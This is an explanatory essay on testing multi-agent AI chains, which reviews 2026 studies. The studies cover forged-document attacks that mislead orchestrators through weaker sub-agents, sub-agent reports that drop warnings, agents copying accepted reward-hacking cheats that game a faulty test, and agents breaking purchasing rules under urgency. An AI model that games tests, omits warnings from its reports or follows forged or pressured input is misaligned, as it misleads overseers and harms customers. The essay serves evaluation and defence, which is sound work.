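A per-agent policy test is useful only if the agent behaves in the chain as it did in the test. If the refund agent breaks its rules more often when other agents supply its input, 300 runs alone without a violation are a poor guide to how it will handle real refunds.

Two papers from November 2026 compared agents' behaviour on the same task with and without the other agents, and both found that it can change a great deal. Most of the change came from what the agents read, which a test of one agent alone can reproduce. Few researchers have made this comparison. Yang and colleagues considered 21 security evaluations suited to it, but only six included it.

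### A strong agent that relies on a weaker one

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI. In both, an orchestrator can give work to sub-agents, which often run on a cheaper model. Each of the 180 tasks was a question about a fictional event, and the answer was in a folder of files. They added forged records that supported a wrong answer and left the genuine record in place. The forgeries contained clues that a careful reader could notice. One attack used a single forged note, and another used several forged documents that agreed with each other.

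In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, respectively. The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed the forgery.

| Who read the files | Claude Code, single note | Claude Code, several documents | Codex, single note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, working alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker model, working alone | 22 | 136 | 58 |
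| Weaker sub-agent, reporting to the orchestrator | 20 | 75 | 44 |
| Equally strong sub-agent, reporting to the orchestrator | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The failures almost disappeared when the sub-agent used the same model as the orchestrator, and they disappeared when a weaker sub-agent read files with no forgery, so delegation alone does not explain them. Wang and Mannby got similar results with other models in a test program they wrote themselves, where the system followed the forgery in 553 of 900 cases with weaker sub-agents and 11 of 540 with equally strong ones.

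The gap between an agent's results alone and in a chain appears only when the strong model can spot a forgery that the weaker one misses. With the clues removed from one type of forgery, Claude Opus 5 accepted 175 of 180 on its own and 173 with the weaker sub-agent. The Codex orchestrator accepted 172 forgeries of the same type on its own even with the clues present. Testing either orchestrator alone would have exposed these weaknesses.

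The paper's title also overstates the result. In tests with several forged documents, Claude Code failed in 75 cases, while its weaker model, tested alone, failed in 136, so the system was noticeably safer than its weakest agent.

### What the sub-agent left out

Claude Code lets researchers read the sub-agent's report to the orchestrator. In the attack with several documents, the orchestrator noted the forgery's doubtful origin in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. When the weaker sub-agent read them instead, its report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 runs. The system gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs without this warning and in 21 of the 96 with it.

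Lost warnings are therefore probably part of the explanation, but the orchestrator also gave less weight to a reported warning than to one it had found itself. In the attack with a single note, losing the warning made no clear difference. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also leads the orchestrator to check less. But in Claude Code they had removed the orchestrator's own file tools, so it could check only by asking a sub-agent again.

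The next experiment used a simulated chain of three agents. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, the worker wrote a report, and a third agent answered the question from that report. Five models took the third role, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. These models made no mistakes in 780 runs with an honest worker. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 runs. When they also received the original source, they again made no mistakes in 780 runs, although the workers were still wrong.

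Access to the source helped in the real product as well. Without a defence, the system followed the forgery in 15 of 40 runs. This fell to 3 when a check required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and to none when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. A check given only a general warning that the files might be unreliable also worked, with 1 failure in 40. The shop should not rely on such a warning, since Gong and colleagues found that general warnings helped less than pointing to the exact mistake.

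### Which separate test would have found the problem

When the strong orchestrator read the files itself, it followed the forgery at most once in 180 cases, so a test of that kind would have missed the failure. In the chain, the orchestrator reads reports instead of files. A better test would have given it a confident report containing the wrong answer, and the three-agent experiment suggests that it would nearly always have failed. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested the refund agent on complete order records but gave it only the records agent's summaries in actual use.

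Testing the weaker model alone did give a warning. It failed in 12%, 32% and 76% of cases, while the system containing it failed in 11%, 24% and 42%. The separate test overestimated the system's failure rate by 1, 8 and 34 percentage points, which is safer than underestimating it.

However, the weaker model alone and the full system often failed on different cases. In Claude Code, the weaker model alone accepted the single forged note in 22 cases. The full system failed in only 5 of those, but also in 15 others. In Codex, the weaker model alone failed in 58 cases, and the full system failed in 20 of those and 24 others. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, since two runs of the same case disagreed 13% of the time. A shop can use the weaker agent's failure rate as a warning about the chain, but it can't expect fixing that agent's failed cases one by one to make the chain safe.

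How far these results apply to refunds depends on how easily an agent can check a record. In a small replication with an archive of policies, the system failed in 14 of 20 cases when a weaker sub-agent read the files and in none when the orchestrator read them. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a quick search could expose the forgery. A purchase date is similarly easy to check, but a claim of approval is hard to check, like the policies in the archive, unless the refund agent can look it up in a log.

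### Agents that copy a colleague's cheating

Other agents can also change how an agent treats its own rules. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

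GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of runs when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, a reviewing agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agent cheated in 59 of the 172 cases (34%). In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

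Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

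Being in a team was not enough to cause cheating. In teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 runs when their instructions included an extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents in a team had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of failure and recommends showing them other agents' graded work. But in many of the experiments, Vaid tested an agent with no teammates running, giving it a prepared record that contained another agent's real cheat and then changing one detail at a time. These experiments reproduced the problem using the same method as a per-agent policy test.

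### How well the cheating results apply to company policies

Neither Vaid nor Wang and Mannby tested a customer-service chain. Vaid's agents also had an unusual reason to cheat, because honest work always failed a visible test. The cheat they copied gave them both a working method and a sign that the system would accept it. A refund agent already knows how to skip a date check, so only the sign of acceptance would be new to it. It could therefore copy a cheat at a rate very different from 94%.

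The rate also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave several models code from agents that had learned to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, and another kind in 15% to 19%. GPT-5.5 copied either kind less than 1% of the time. A good result for one model, or for one kind of rule-breaking, is therefore weak evidence about another.

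*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a rule closer to a company's policy. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants, with instructions that mentioned an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000. Suppliers with the environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was neutrally worded and weakly enforced, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 8% of runs. After it read that another company had been fined, it chose one in 92%.

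Bad examples had less effect than this good one. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models. An employee's urgent request with a deadline was far more damaging, reducing every model's compliance to 9% or less under the same weak enforcement. The intake agent could have a similar effect on the refund agent by writing that a customer is about to board a flight and needs the money immediately. These tests used single agents, so the shop could run similar ones without assembling its chain.

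### What a separate test has to include

The shop should base its test handoffs on real ones, and some should leave out the kind of warning that the weaker sub-agent omitted in Claude Code. Real examples made a large difference in one of Vaid's experiments, where agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 runs but copied the experimenters' own versions in only 11 of 84.

A test also has to deliver false information by the same route as in service, because the route affects whether an agent accepts it. Wang and Mannby gave agents an identical false report in two ways. Agents accepted it in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a colleague. In a separate comparison of 18 models, those more easily misled by forged documents tended to be less easily misled by a colleague's unsupported claim. GPT-5.6 Sol changed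 its answer every time in response to forged documents and never in response to a colleague's claim.

The agent under test should have the same model, instructions, tools and case history as it has in service. A shortened prompt could easily leave out a sentence like the one about acceptance in Vaid's experiment. If the refund agent gets notes from earlier cases in service, the test should include them too.

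Some of those notes should show colleagues breaking the rules. For example, the history might describe a refund that an agent paid on a 45-day-old order without checking the date, followed by the words "case closed successfully". The engineer can run the same case with and without this note and compare how often the tested agent breaks the rules. A third version, in which a manager later reversed the refund, would show whether correcting the record is enough or whether the shop should hide such notes from its agents.

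Reid and colleagues go further and advise companies to test the system instead of its components, because some failures develop only over many rounds of interaction. Cheating spread gradually through Vaid's networks, which supports their concern. Only running the agents together can show how often cheating starts and how far it spreads, but testing agents separately showed which sentence or label in the record changed their behaviour.

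### Checking the assumptions behind a test

Every separate test makes assumptions about the other agents. Program verification has a method for dealing with such assumptions, called assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that one part of a program works correctly if its neighbours behave in a stated way, then proves that they do behave that way. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, cite Jones (1983) and Pnueli (1985) for the approach and give its simplest rule:

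1. If assumption A holds, component M₁ has property P.
2. Component M₂ always satisfies A.
3. Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

In the refund chain, M₁ could be the refund agent and M₂ the records agent. P is the rule that the shop never refunds an order more than 30 days old, and A is the assumption that every purchase date in a handoff matches the database. Testing the refund agent only with correct dates checks whether it follows P when A holds. The shop cannot conclude that the whole chain follows P until it has also tested whether the records agent always supplies correct dates.

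Tests of language models produce failure rates instead of proofs, but a similar rule still works:

chance of a breach ≤ chance that A fails + chance of a breach when A holds.

If the records agent gives a wrong date in 2% of cases, and the refund agent pays for an old order in 0.5% of the cases with a correct date, the chain pays for an old order in at most 2.5% of cases. This limit holds even if the two agents tend to fail on the same cases, as long as the tests contain the same mix of cases as real service.

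An agent that needs fewer assumptions is easier to trust. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe the "weakest assumption", which excludes only the behaviour that would make the component fail. If the refund agent always looks up the date itself, the shop only has to assume that the database is correct, not that the handoff contains the right date. The simple rule does not allow circular reasoning, so it suits a fixed sequence like the refund chain better than an orchestrator and a specialist that each depend on the other's messages.

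The method is hard to apply to free-text handoffs because the assumption has to be precise enough to check. A program can compare a date with the database, but it cannot easily check that a summary mentions every reason to doubt a record, which is the assumption that failed in Claude Code. An engineer also cannot list every phrase that might suggest to the refund agent that a colleague has approved an exception.

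Existing tools mostly avoid this difficulty by checking other things. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) can check before a chain goes into service whether every route to a payment passes through a person, but it does not check the content of the agents' messages. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) states assumptions and guarantees for a single agent and checks them against its tool calls. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorized limit. The system reports which of the two failed, so an engineer knows whether to look for the fault in the agent or in its surroundings.

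On tasks from seven customer-service areas, this system raised the share of forbidden requests that an agent handled safely from 32% to 98%, with almost no loss on permitted ones. But in a separate test on recorded conversations, it missed unsafe behaviour that depended on the meaning of the text. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as only a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists contracts between agents as a direction for future research. It also reports that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, so a person would need to check any contract that a model wrote.

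The shop can still apply the method to part of its chain. If code fills in the purchase date, order number and verification result, programs can check the assumptions about those fields in every case. For the remaining free text, the shop can regularly compare a sample of real handoffs with the ones in its tests. If the records agent starts writing something new, such as "the customer seems trustworthy", the engineer should add that phrase to the refund agent's tests.
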